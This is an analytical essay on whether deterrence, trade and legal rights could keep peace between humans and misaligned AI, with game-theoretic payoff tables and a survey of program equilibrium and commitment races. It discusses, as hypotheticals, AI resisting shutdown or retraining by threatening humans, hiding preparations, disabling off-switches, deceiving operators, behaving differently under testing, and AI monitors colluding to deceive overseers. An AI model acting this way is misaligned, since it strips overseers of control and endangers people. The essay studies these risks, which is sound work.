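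However, most goals require more than survival. To build something or run experiments, an AI would need chips and electricity, which come from large factories and power stations that humans can reach. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. They compare it to burning crops before an invading army, except that humans might suffer only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

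They offer this as a sketch, and it has gaps. Chips already in use would keep working, and a finished model needs few of them to run, so the threat would endanger an AI's plans for growth more than its existence. A patient AI might accept the loss and rebuild the factories later. An AI with one short task to finish would not care about future chips. Humans would also have to know which kind of AI they were facing, and they may not be able to identify a goal that emerged by accident in training by examining the model.

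### Does an AI weigh costs?

Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour. They doubt that an uncontrolled AI would share the incentives that make deterrence work among humans. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, they think sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect.

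Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, which would give it something to lose. To escape human control, it would also need to predict how people will react and choose its actions accordingly, and these abilities would let it respond to a threat. CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, could already persuade human players to form alliances that it later broke, which suggests that an AI opponent can bargain but may not keep its word.

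An AI without these abilities would be closer to a natural disaster, but it would usually be easier to defeat. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that cannot reason about other agents' choices would not expect anyone to turn it off, so it would take no precautions. The exception would be something like a computer worm, which makes no plans but spreads faster than people can remove it. Humans would have to stop it by denial, using secure networks and backups, because it would not respond to punishment.

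The argument from replication and independent energy is harder to answer. An AI that no longer needed anything humans could destroy would be close to the high-power band, where deterrence fails by definition. Generous and colleagues are right about the strongest rogue AI, but it does not follow that threats are useless against an AI that still depends on human power stations.

They also warn that developers train AI on publicly available descriptions of how humans would detect and resist it, which they compare to handing an enemy the war plans. They advise keeping more of this secret, but a threat can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, as Schelling's point about secret doomsday machines implies. Humans would have to reveal that they could retaliate, and what would provoke them, while hiding the details that would help an AI disable their weapons.

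### What humans could credibly threaten

A threat also deters an AI only if the AI expects to be better off behaving than attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that this condition fails under present law. An AI is its owner's property, and companies routinely replace their software with better versions. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap. A misaligned AI can therefore expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it even if it has harmed nobody, so the threat of a further penalty gives it almost no additional reason not to attack.

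In the condition *G* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*, suppose an AI would lose 1,000 units if it were shut down (*L*). If it expects a 95% chance of shutdown after an attack (*q*) and a 90% chance if it does nothing (*r*), the threat outweighs only gains (*G*) below 50. If good behaviour lowered *r* to 10%, the threat would outweigh any gain below 850. Humans could therefore greatly strengthen deterrence without new weapons by credibly promising not to shut down a peaceful AI. But they would be promising to keep running a system known to have the wrong goals, and its owner would have strong reasons to break the promise. Salib and Goldstein hope to solve this problem by giving AI legal rights.

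Humans would also need a means of retaliation that worked. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines three ways the United States could respond quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The pulses and the internet shutdown would do enormous harm to the people they were supposed to protect. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, and humans might lose control of the hunter programs. He therefore gives priority to planning together beforehand and preventing the situation from arising.

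Vermeer asks whether these measures would defeat an AI. He leaves out deterrence and persuasion, though he thinks they would probably be critical parts of a wider strategy. A measure too unreliable to win a war may still deter one, as Salib and Goldstein observe about an off-switch that works only some of the time. Such a switch is most useful when the AI already does well out of peace. Suppose an AI that attacked would get everything, worth 100, if the switch failed, and nothing if it worked. If peace gave the AI 60, a switch with more than a 40% chance of working would be enough to deter it, and if peace gave it 90, any chance above 10% would be enough.

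This assumes that the switch would survive until humans needed it. An AI planning an attack would try to disable the switch first, perhaps by breaking into the network that controlled it or deceiving the operators, just as a nuclear attacker would aim at the other side's missiles. Humans could keep the controls off any network and divide them among people in different countries, but this would make it harder to respond quickly.

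The AI would also have to believe that humans would carry out the threat. A government might hesitate to shut down the internet or wreck its own economy, especially if an AI took power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify such a response. An automatic dead hand would avoid this hesitation, but a false alarm could set it off. An AI might even trigger it deliberately to hurt a rival AI.

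### Could AI deter humans?

An AI might also use deterrence to protect itself from humans. In some ways this would be easier than deterring an AI, because humans are easy to find, cannot back themselves up, and usually weigh the risk of death. An AI could threaten that if anyone tried to shut it down, its surviving copies would attack power grids or release a dangerous virus.

For mutual deterrence to work, the AI must be able to do humans great harm, and humans must know it. Getting to that point would be dangerous for both sides. If the AI announced its threat before its copies and weapons were secure, humans would have a strong reason to destroy it at once. The AI would therefore do better to hide its preparations, and people who suspected this would have a reason to attack any AI that might be preparing such a threat.

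The AI would also have to convince humans that they would be safe if they left it running. Its threat might restrain officials who saw a 60% chance of catastrophe from trying to shut it down and a 20% chance from leaving it on. But if they thought the AI would eventually turn on them anyway, they would have little reason to wait. A misaligned AI that was still growing stronger would find it very hard to give this assurance. And it would have to deter every government and company able to act against it, since any one willing to take the risk could start a war that involved them all.

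Salib and Goldstein explain why a failure of deterrence could be so destructive. An AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to turn it off would face reprisals from many other people, so if it attacked at all, it would have reason to disable everyone who could strike back. Humans who only partly disabled a misaligned AI would also risk retaliation. As with vulnerable nuclear arsenals, the hope of preventing retaliation encourages an attacker to aim for total victory. For an AI, that could mean killing or disarming almost everyone.

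If mutual deterrence held, humans would still be living beside a misaligned AI that could kill a great many of them at any time. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AI could eventually become like superpowers that won't consider war because they would lose too much. But the superpowers came close to nuclear war several times. Humanity would probably have survived such a war, whereas an AI with a deadly enough biological weapon might leave no survivors if deterrence failed even once.

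### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Deterrence can keep the peace and still leave humans very little. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of all resources. The AI can then expect 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% of everything from fighting, and humans can expect about 1%. Any peaceful division must therefore leave humans with between 1% and 2%.

The value of a 2% share depends on what the two sides are dividing. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 2% of it would be twice what humans have today. Land is different, because AI can't make much more of it. Farms now cover about a third of the world's land, so if humans kept only 2% and farmed all of it, they would have about one-sixteenth as much farmland as today. With present methods that might feed several hundred million people, so humans would avoid extinction but lose most of their population.

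As long as humans could survive on less than 2%, they would probably accept almost any offer, because war would bring a 99% chance of losing everything. If they needed more than 2%, say 3%, no settlement could save them. The AI would refuse to give them 3%, because it would keep only 97% and could expect 98% from war. Humans would refuse anything less, because a 1% chance of winning is better than certain death. Both sides would choose war, even though neither had misjudged the odds and both could be trusted to keep their promises. Fearon's model avoids this outcome by assuming that any share, however small, is worth something to the side that gets it.

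Humans could get better terms by making war more damaging, even if they were no more likely to win it. In the following figures, the AI's chance of victory stays at 99%.

| Share of resources that war destroys | Least the AI will accept | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 20.8% |

If humans needed 3% to survive, they would only have to raise the destruction from 1% to just over 2%. This is the best argument for Salib and Goldstein's threat to chip production, since such a threat could secure a tolerable peace for people who would almost certainly lose a war. But the destruction has to fall on things the AI wants, and humans must be able to cause it even while losing. An AI that kept growing stronger would look for ways to protect its factories or do without them, and as it succeeded, the share it was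 willing to leave to humans would shrink again.

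## Whether law could keep the peace between AI and humans

A threat is most likely to deter an AI that already benefits from peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could make peace more valuable to a misaligned AI by giving it the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They propose this to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or can suffer.

The argument starts with a game between two players, humans and an AI. Each can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, attacking means doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals.

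| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and end up with 2,000 between them instead of the 6,000 they would have had if both had held back.

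Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes resources the loser would have used, that it is better to attack than to be caught defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one. They accept that a stag hunt or a game of chicken might describe the situation better, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Attacking a passive opponent is unattractive once it is worth less than 3,000. An AI that depended on power stations and mines run by humans might get only 2,500 from destroying them, and would then rather leave peaceful humans alone. But that would not be enough for peace if humans could still gain 5,000 by shutting down a passive AI, because they would attack and the AI would fight back to avoid getting nothing.

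Current law gives companies another reason to attack a misaligned AI. A company that replaces the AI gets all the benefit of a better product, while the AI could retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side.

### Why penalties and protection are not enough

Threatened penalties add little when an AI already expects its owner to shut it down. A government could instead forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, while still letting its owner make it work all the time on human projects. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such a law gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. This peace is odd because humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and ignored it, it could get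 5,000 by attacking them.

A small change in the payoffs can make this kind of peace impossible. If attacking a passive side is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans who exploit an obedient AI have only 3,999 to share with it. They must give the AI more than 1,000, or it will prefer war, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they will prefer to leave it alone. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so no split can satisfy both conditions.

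The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Everything it gains comes from humans, so the more valuable its work becomes, the more humans could gain by repealing the law. If the AI's power is growing, humans also have the usual motive for preventive war. An AI that expects humans to break their promise is back in the original game, where it does best by attacking first.

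### How trade changes the game

Courts could enforce ordinary bargains between AI and humans, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design, but not a promise by one side not to destroy the other.

Salib and Goldstein describe a buyer and a seller who each have something worth 1 to them and would end up with 3 if they traded. Without a court, a trader who takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing back ends up with 5 and the victim with nothing, so neither will risk trading. If a court makes cheats pay damages and legal costs, a cheat ends up with only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

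At present an AI cannot rely on such bargains. Nobody has to keep a promise to it, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Contract rights would let it enforce promises, and property rights would let it keep the proceeds. It would also need tort rights, which let people sue over injuries and damage. Without them, others could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to traders it had imprisoned, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

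One exchange worth 3 cannot compete with a prize of 5,000, but trading partners can go on trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. The game becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is a stag hunt, so legal rights make peace possible but don't rule out war. A side that expects the other to trade does best by trading, but a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

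How much trust peace requires depends on the value of trade. Let lasting trade be worth *V* to each side, and let *p* be the chance that the other side will attack at the start. Trading is then worth (1 − *p*)*V*, and attacking is worth 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

*p* < (*V* − 5,000) / (*V* − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still better |
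|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 98% |

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be enormous, in which case even a suspicious AI would trade. If the gains only just exceeded 5,000, as their table allows, slight suspicion would be enough to start a war. They suggest humans could build trust by granting rights before AI is dangerous. Humans would be giving up work they could have taken for nothing, so the AI would have some reason to think they were sincere.

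The figure of 1,667 exchanges also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000, no better than an attack. That discount is about 20% a year if exchanges are daily, which a patient AI would easily stay below, but only 0.7% a year if they are monthly. A small but constant risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting.

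The model also undervalues a late attack, which makes peace look easier to keep. In the article's appendix, which uses smaller numbers, two sides that trade for three rounds get 12 points each, while one that attacks a peaceful partner gets 10 in total, even if it waits until the last round. A real attacker would probably keep much of what it had already earned. If it kept the 8 points from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Past profits do not protect a trading partner, so peace requires that future trade always be worth more than an attack.

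The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This experiment is the best evidence that trade itself changes people's behaviour. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Unlike the groups in these studies, however, an AI might expect that it could soon do without humans.

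### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI became better than humans at every task, it could still have a reason to trade with them, because of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself, so she hires the accountant.

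An AI can copy itself, so it may run short of chips rather than time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Controlling repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes, so it might pay humans to maintain its servers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than controlling robots, however clever it became.

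The result changes if the AI is short of electricity. Humans need energy to live, and the AI could do the same repairs with less of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope a powerful AI would help build fusion reactors, which might leave chips as the scarce resource.

Even when humans have a comparative advantage, they may not be able to live on what they earn from it. Suppose a worker's repairs save the AI chip time worth $10 a day, but the land and energy that keep the worker alive would be worth $15 a day to the AI. The AI would profit from hiring the worker, but it would profit more from taking the land and energy. Similarly, many horses and mules on American farms could still pull a plough but were no longer worth their feed, and their number fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about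 3 million in 1960.

Humans, unlike horses, own land and could live on the rent. But having to pay rent would give the AI a reason to seize the land unless a war would cost more. Only goods and services that the AI would lose in a war give it a reason to keep the peace. Selling it land or minerals would help for a while, but once the AI had bought what it wanted, humans would need to offer something else.

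### Rights that could strengthen an opponent

An AI that can earn money can also buy weapons, influence and better hardware. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold three rights that humans often have:

- **Self-improvement.** Rapid gains in ability could shift the balance of power and give humans a reason to break their promises.
- **Reproduction.** An AI can copy itself almost instantly, and a large population of copies that worked together might no longer need peace.
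- **Privacy.** Secrecy would let an AI develop dangerous abilities unseen and make it harder for the two sides to agree about who would win a war.

They take no firm position on votes and free speech for AI. Foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without having either.

The rights would come with duties. An AI might have to record how it used its computing power, share copies of its model with regulators, and stay out of weapons and politics. It might also have to avoid improving at some tasks that humans still did better, which would keep human work valuable but deny people some of the benefits of better AI. A court could fine an AI that broke the rules or ban it from certain kinds of business, as it can with a dishonest lawyer. These penalties could deter an AI because its rights would give it something to lose.

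Ordinary damages would be too small because an AI that secretly bought chips for a weapons project, for example, might not yet have harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how far the breach had moved the AI towards power that humans could no longer check.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI rights could also backfire by making AI agents powerful enough to shape the law in their own interests, as some companies became after the law recognised them as legal persons. A ban on buying political influence would address this only if officials kept enforcing it against some of the richest parties in the economy.

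Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if those rights let a moderately powerful AI grow so strong that humans could neither hurt it nor offer it anything. Humans would then be sure to lose a war they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would reduce the overall risk, because in their model war is almost certain without rights.

That conclusion depends heavily on the first payoff table. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning an early war. If war is certain without rights, granting rights improves humans' chances of avoiding defeat as long as the risk that the AI will outgrow them and attack is below 50%. But if there is only a 30% chance of war without rights, humans already have an 85% chance of avoiding defeat, and rights would help only if that risk were below 15%. Anyone who thinks humans could control a moderate-power AI for a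 long time has reason to be much more cautious about granting it rights.

The model also treats humans as one player. In practice, rights might apply in one country and not in another, and any of several governments or companies might attack. If ten of them each had an independent 5% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40%. When lasting trade is worth 5,500 in the model, an AI does better by attacking once that chance exceeds 33%, assuming that any one of the ten could destroy it. The AI might therefore attack even though each government or company would probably remain peaceful.

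Treating AI as one player raises a similar problem, because a bargain with one system would not bind a rival system with different goals.

### Which AI a court would punish

Courts can enforce an AI's duties only if they can tell which AI broke them. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues discuss this problem in *How to Count AIs* (2026). A person who commits fraud has one body and usually one name, whereas an AI agent can copy itself, split its work among several systems, or merge with another agent.

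An AI might borrow money, make 1,000 copies of itself and shut down the original. If one copy then committed fraud, deleting it would hardly matter to an AI whose other copies had the same goals. Banning every copy would be a more serious penalty, but it would also hurt the customers of the other 999 copies, some of which might have developed different aims since. A court could make a human owner pay, but an AI that held its own property might not have one. And if the dishonest copy had merged with an innocent agent, the court would have to decide whether the new system owed the debt.

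Companies can also split, merge and change their managers, so the law attaches their debts to a registered entity with its own assets. Governments could similarly require every AI that makes contracts to act through a registered account, which it would forfeit if caught committing fraud. If a fraud would bring in $1 million that nobody could recover, and courts detected half of all frauds, the account would have to hold more than $2 million for the expected loss to exceed the gain and deter the fraud. Even that would restrain only an AI that wanted to keep trading, since one about to seize power would not care about losing the money.

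Kolt is doubtful about sanctions in general. Developers may not want to include a way to disable a profitable agent. Humans may be unable to disable an agent much more capable than they are. And nobody knows whether threats that deter people and companies would deter AI, since its motives may be very different.

### Training AI to obey the law

Developers might instead train AI to obey the law for its own sake, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Such agents would refuse to break the law even when the people they worked for told them to.

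Kolt connects the choice between punishment and training to an old debate about why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised looking at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man, who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that a working legal system also needs people who treat its rules as standards they ought to follow. An AI agent that treated rules this way would follow them even when nobody could catch it, and a court would not have to work out which copy of it had done what.

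Checking whether the training had worked would be hard. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently. A very capable agent might avoid obvious offences and commit others that humans could not detect.

Obeying the letter of the law may not be enough either. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines an AI that knows the world's financial data and all its laws, and is told to make as much profit as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans would never notice. Billions of agents could also do great harm through small decisions that are each lawful. Human law may also be hard to apply to AI because it often depends on human traits, such as the "guilty mind" that most crimes require. Developers could avoid that difficulty by training agents not to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it.

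A more basic objection is that developers who could reliably train an AI to obey the law would already have solved much of the alignment problem, whereas Salib and Goldstein assume they have failed to solve it. But obedience to law may be easier to train than good goals in general. An AI could want something useless to humans and still refuse to kill or steal for it, which would make it more like a ruthless but honest company than an invading army. Sanctions would then be a second defence against AIs whose training had failed.

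When Kolt wrote in early 2026, the written constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude did not include obeying the law among its absolute rules. He suggests that governments could require such documents to direct AI more explicitly to obey the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that all AI constitutions could in principle begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest.

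### When the police and the courts run on AI

All these proposals need someone to write, interpret and enforce the law, and AI has begun to do some of that work. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws, and that some American federal judges have used it for research and for drafting opinions. Several Claude models helped write Claude's constitution. An AI that helps write or enforce the rules for AI could make them more lenient.

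AI could enforce some laws much more thoroughly than people do, by watching every street camera and punishing every minor offence. That would make ordinary crime harder, but Kolt fears it would also let governments crush protest and punish people before they could challenge an unjust law in court.

AI enforcement could also weaken the division of power among soldiers, judges and officials. Kolt expects most AI agents to run on a few models. If police, prosecutors and judges all used the same model, a single flaw or hidden instruction could affect them all.

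With AI in these jobs, the monopoly on violence would in practice belong to whoever the machines obeyed, whether an elected government, a general, or the company that trained the model. A leader with an obedient machine army would not have to fear a refusal like the one that ended the 1991 coup in Moscow. AI soldiers of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues propose would refuse an illegal order, perhaps more reliably than humans would. But a ruler who could retrain them could train them to obey, and one who controlled the legislature could make the order legal. If nobody could control the machines, they would hold the monopoly themselves, even if people still thought the government was in charge.

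Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control without any AI attacking them. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if many of their leaders would rather not. Each replacement may make sense by itself, but together they remove institutions' main reasons to serve ordinary people. In a passage Kolt quotes, Kulveit and colleagues warn that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

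This undermines one of the conditions for a safe monopoly on violence, that the enforcers depend on the people they rule. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If most of that money came from AI companies instead, a strike or a tax revolt would give citizens much less power over the government. Humans could lose their influence even if AI had no hostile goals and did exactly what each company or ministry asked.

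States look after many people who neither work nor fight, such as young children and pensioners, but those people have relatives who do both, and pensioners vote. No state has yet governed a population in which almost nobody was useful to it. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Several are harsh autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government no longer needs most of its citizens' money. However, the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, police and army, and a government that ran on AI would not.

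## Whether AI agents would restrain one another, and whether that would protect humans

Many AI agents with different goals, rather than a single AI, might run companies, courts and armies. Each would have to take account of the others as well as of humans. They might restrain one another as states do, or more effectively. But peace among AIs would not by itself make humans safe, just as a treaty between two empires can harm the people who live between them.

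### Why capable agents might still fight

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) extends Fearon's explanations of war to AGI. It lists the ways rational agents could end up fighting when they would all have preferred another outcome. The essay is from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs.

| Cause | How it leads to a fight | What might prevent it |
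|---|---|---|
| Private information | Agents hide or misstate their strength or resolve | Letting rivals inspect them |
| No way to commit | An agent cannot bind itself to a deal | Code that others can read, or a jointly built successor |
| A prize that agents can't divide | The loser of a lottery fights anyway | A binding promise to accept the draw |
| Miscoordination | Each stands firm because it expects the other to give way | No complete remedy |
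| A bad equilibrium | Each attacks because it correctly expects an attack | Talking beforehand |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent suspects that its rival attacks cooperators | Knowing the rival's strategy |

Clifton thinks the last two are unlikely among capable agents. The other four are familiar from human wars, but AI agents may have better ways to deal with some of them.

An AI could let a rival examine a copy of it. If that would expose a weakness, both sides could make copies that inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make all agents reveal it. The strongest agent proves its strength, the next strongest must then do the same to avoid looking weaker than it is, and so on.

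Two AIs could make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". States have no equivalent, because no government can create a new ruler for both countries and check what that ruler wants.

These abilities may arrive too late. An AI that stops to design a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another, and they would then be little better than humans at avoiding war. And some agents may be so complicated that a rival could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that require a great deal of computation.

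An agent that values a rival's losses will also accept fewer settlements. In the earlier example, war between equals destroys 20% of the stake, so each side accepts any peaceful share above 40%. If each side also counts every unit its rival gets as half a unit lost to itself, it will demand at least 46.7%, and the bargaining range shrinks from 20 percentage points to under 7. If it counts a rival's unit as a full unit lost, it will accept no less than half, which leaves an even split as the only possible settlement. Clifton warns that developers could produce such spite by accident if they select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then improve its relative score as well by harming an opponent as by doing better itself.

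### Programs that read each other

The theory of program equilibrium shows how readable code could make promises credible. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects gains 1 unit and costs the other 2:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 each | A 0, B 3 |
| **A defects** | A 3, B 0 | 1 each |

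If the two play once, both defect and each get 1. Suppose instead that each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest example of a cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switched to a different program would get at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect, so neither player has a reason to switch. This cooperation requires no outside enforcer or repeated rounds. But CliqueBot is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one copy makes both defect.

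*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, because each one's choice depends on the other's. They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages.

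FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get more by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Payoff against its own copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 0 |
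| Always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot cooperates with programs that cooperate only if it does, and exploits programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues were writing about abstract programs, but humans might be in the position of a program that always cooperates if they could neither read an AI's code nor make their own behaviour depend on it.

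Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs, but A could end up simulating B simulating A without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but with a small probability cooperates without running a simulation. If that probability is 5%, two such programs will stop after about 20 runs on average. With three players, each run can start two more, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop unless the probability is at least 50%. The method may therefore fail for groups of more than two agents.

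Little of this is ready for use. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that some programs one would expect to defect against each other cooperate, and some one would expect to cooperate defect. One of the ten open problems they listed was what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this only in 2026, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Those programs take a few lines of code, whereas a large AI model has billions of numerical weights that nobody can yet read to prove what the model will do.

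Duclaux and colleagues also consider agents that have only partial information about each other, such as which company made them. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because developers often rely on one AI to check another, and if both AIs would gain by keeping quiet, cooperating means deceiving the humans in charge.

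### Commitments made too early

Binding commitments are dangerous if agents make them before they know what others have done. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the game of chicken, where the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment it can't change, so it wants to commit first. Two agents in a hurry may each throw away the wheel without seeing the other do it.

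Suppose two AIs dispute a resource worth 100, and each can lock in a demand for 60 or for 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight and are left with 10 each. An AI then does best by demanding 60 if it thinks the other is less than 25% likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 20%, both demand 60 and together they lose 80 of the 100.

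An agent could instead promise to lower its demand if the two agents' demands clashed. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that seeing this promise would give a rival a reason to demand more, so each agent may prefer to leave its own demand unconditional.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni models these choices with two agents, Alice and Bob. Each chooses a program that will decide what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

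Until then, each agent can commit itself wholly or in part, for example by handing its decisions to a successor. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Bob might close his channels because Alice has less reason to commit to a high demand if she knows he won't see it in time to be influenced. But Alice can reason the same way, and then each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

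For this reason DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other is actually doing. The model leaves out secrets, bluffing, reputation and third parties. It shows that agents that can make perfectly credible promises could still fight, but it gives no estimate of how often.

Threats add to the danger. Brutal threats are fairly rare among people, partly because it is hard to convince anyone that you would carry them out even if doing so badly hurt you. An AI might make such a threat convincing by altering its own code. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different mathematical definitions of a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees bullying in a demand that the other considers fair, and neither can back down.

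The faster AI agents act, the less time there is to correct mistakes. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices recovered after trading paused for five seconds in one important futures market. If AI agents attacked each other's computers at similar speed, there would be no comparable way to pause the attacks unless the agents or humans had built one beforehand.

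The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make failed bargains less destructive without changing who gets what. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it cares about some harmless act, such as a rival simulating clouds, as much as it cares about a real injury. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. Another proposal is a renegotiation program, which would move the AIs to a less destructive outcome when their demands conflict. In an example from the center's agenda, one AI demands 50% and the other 80%, and failure to agree would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize power, but neither would use the device.

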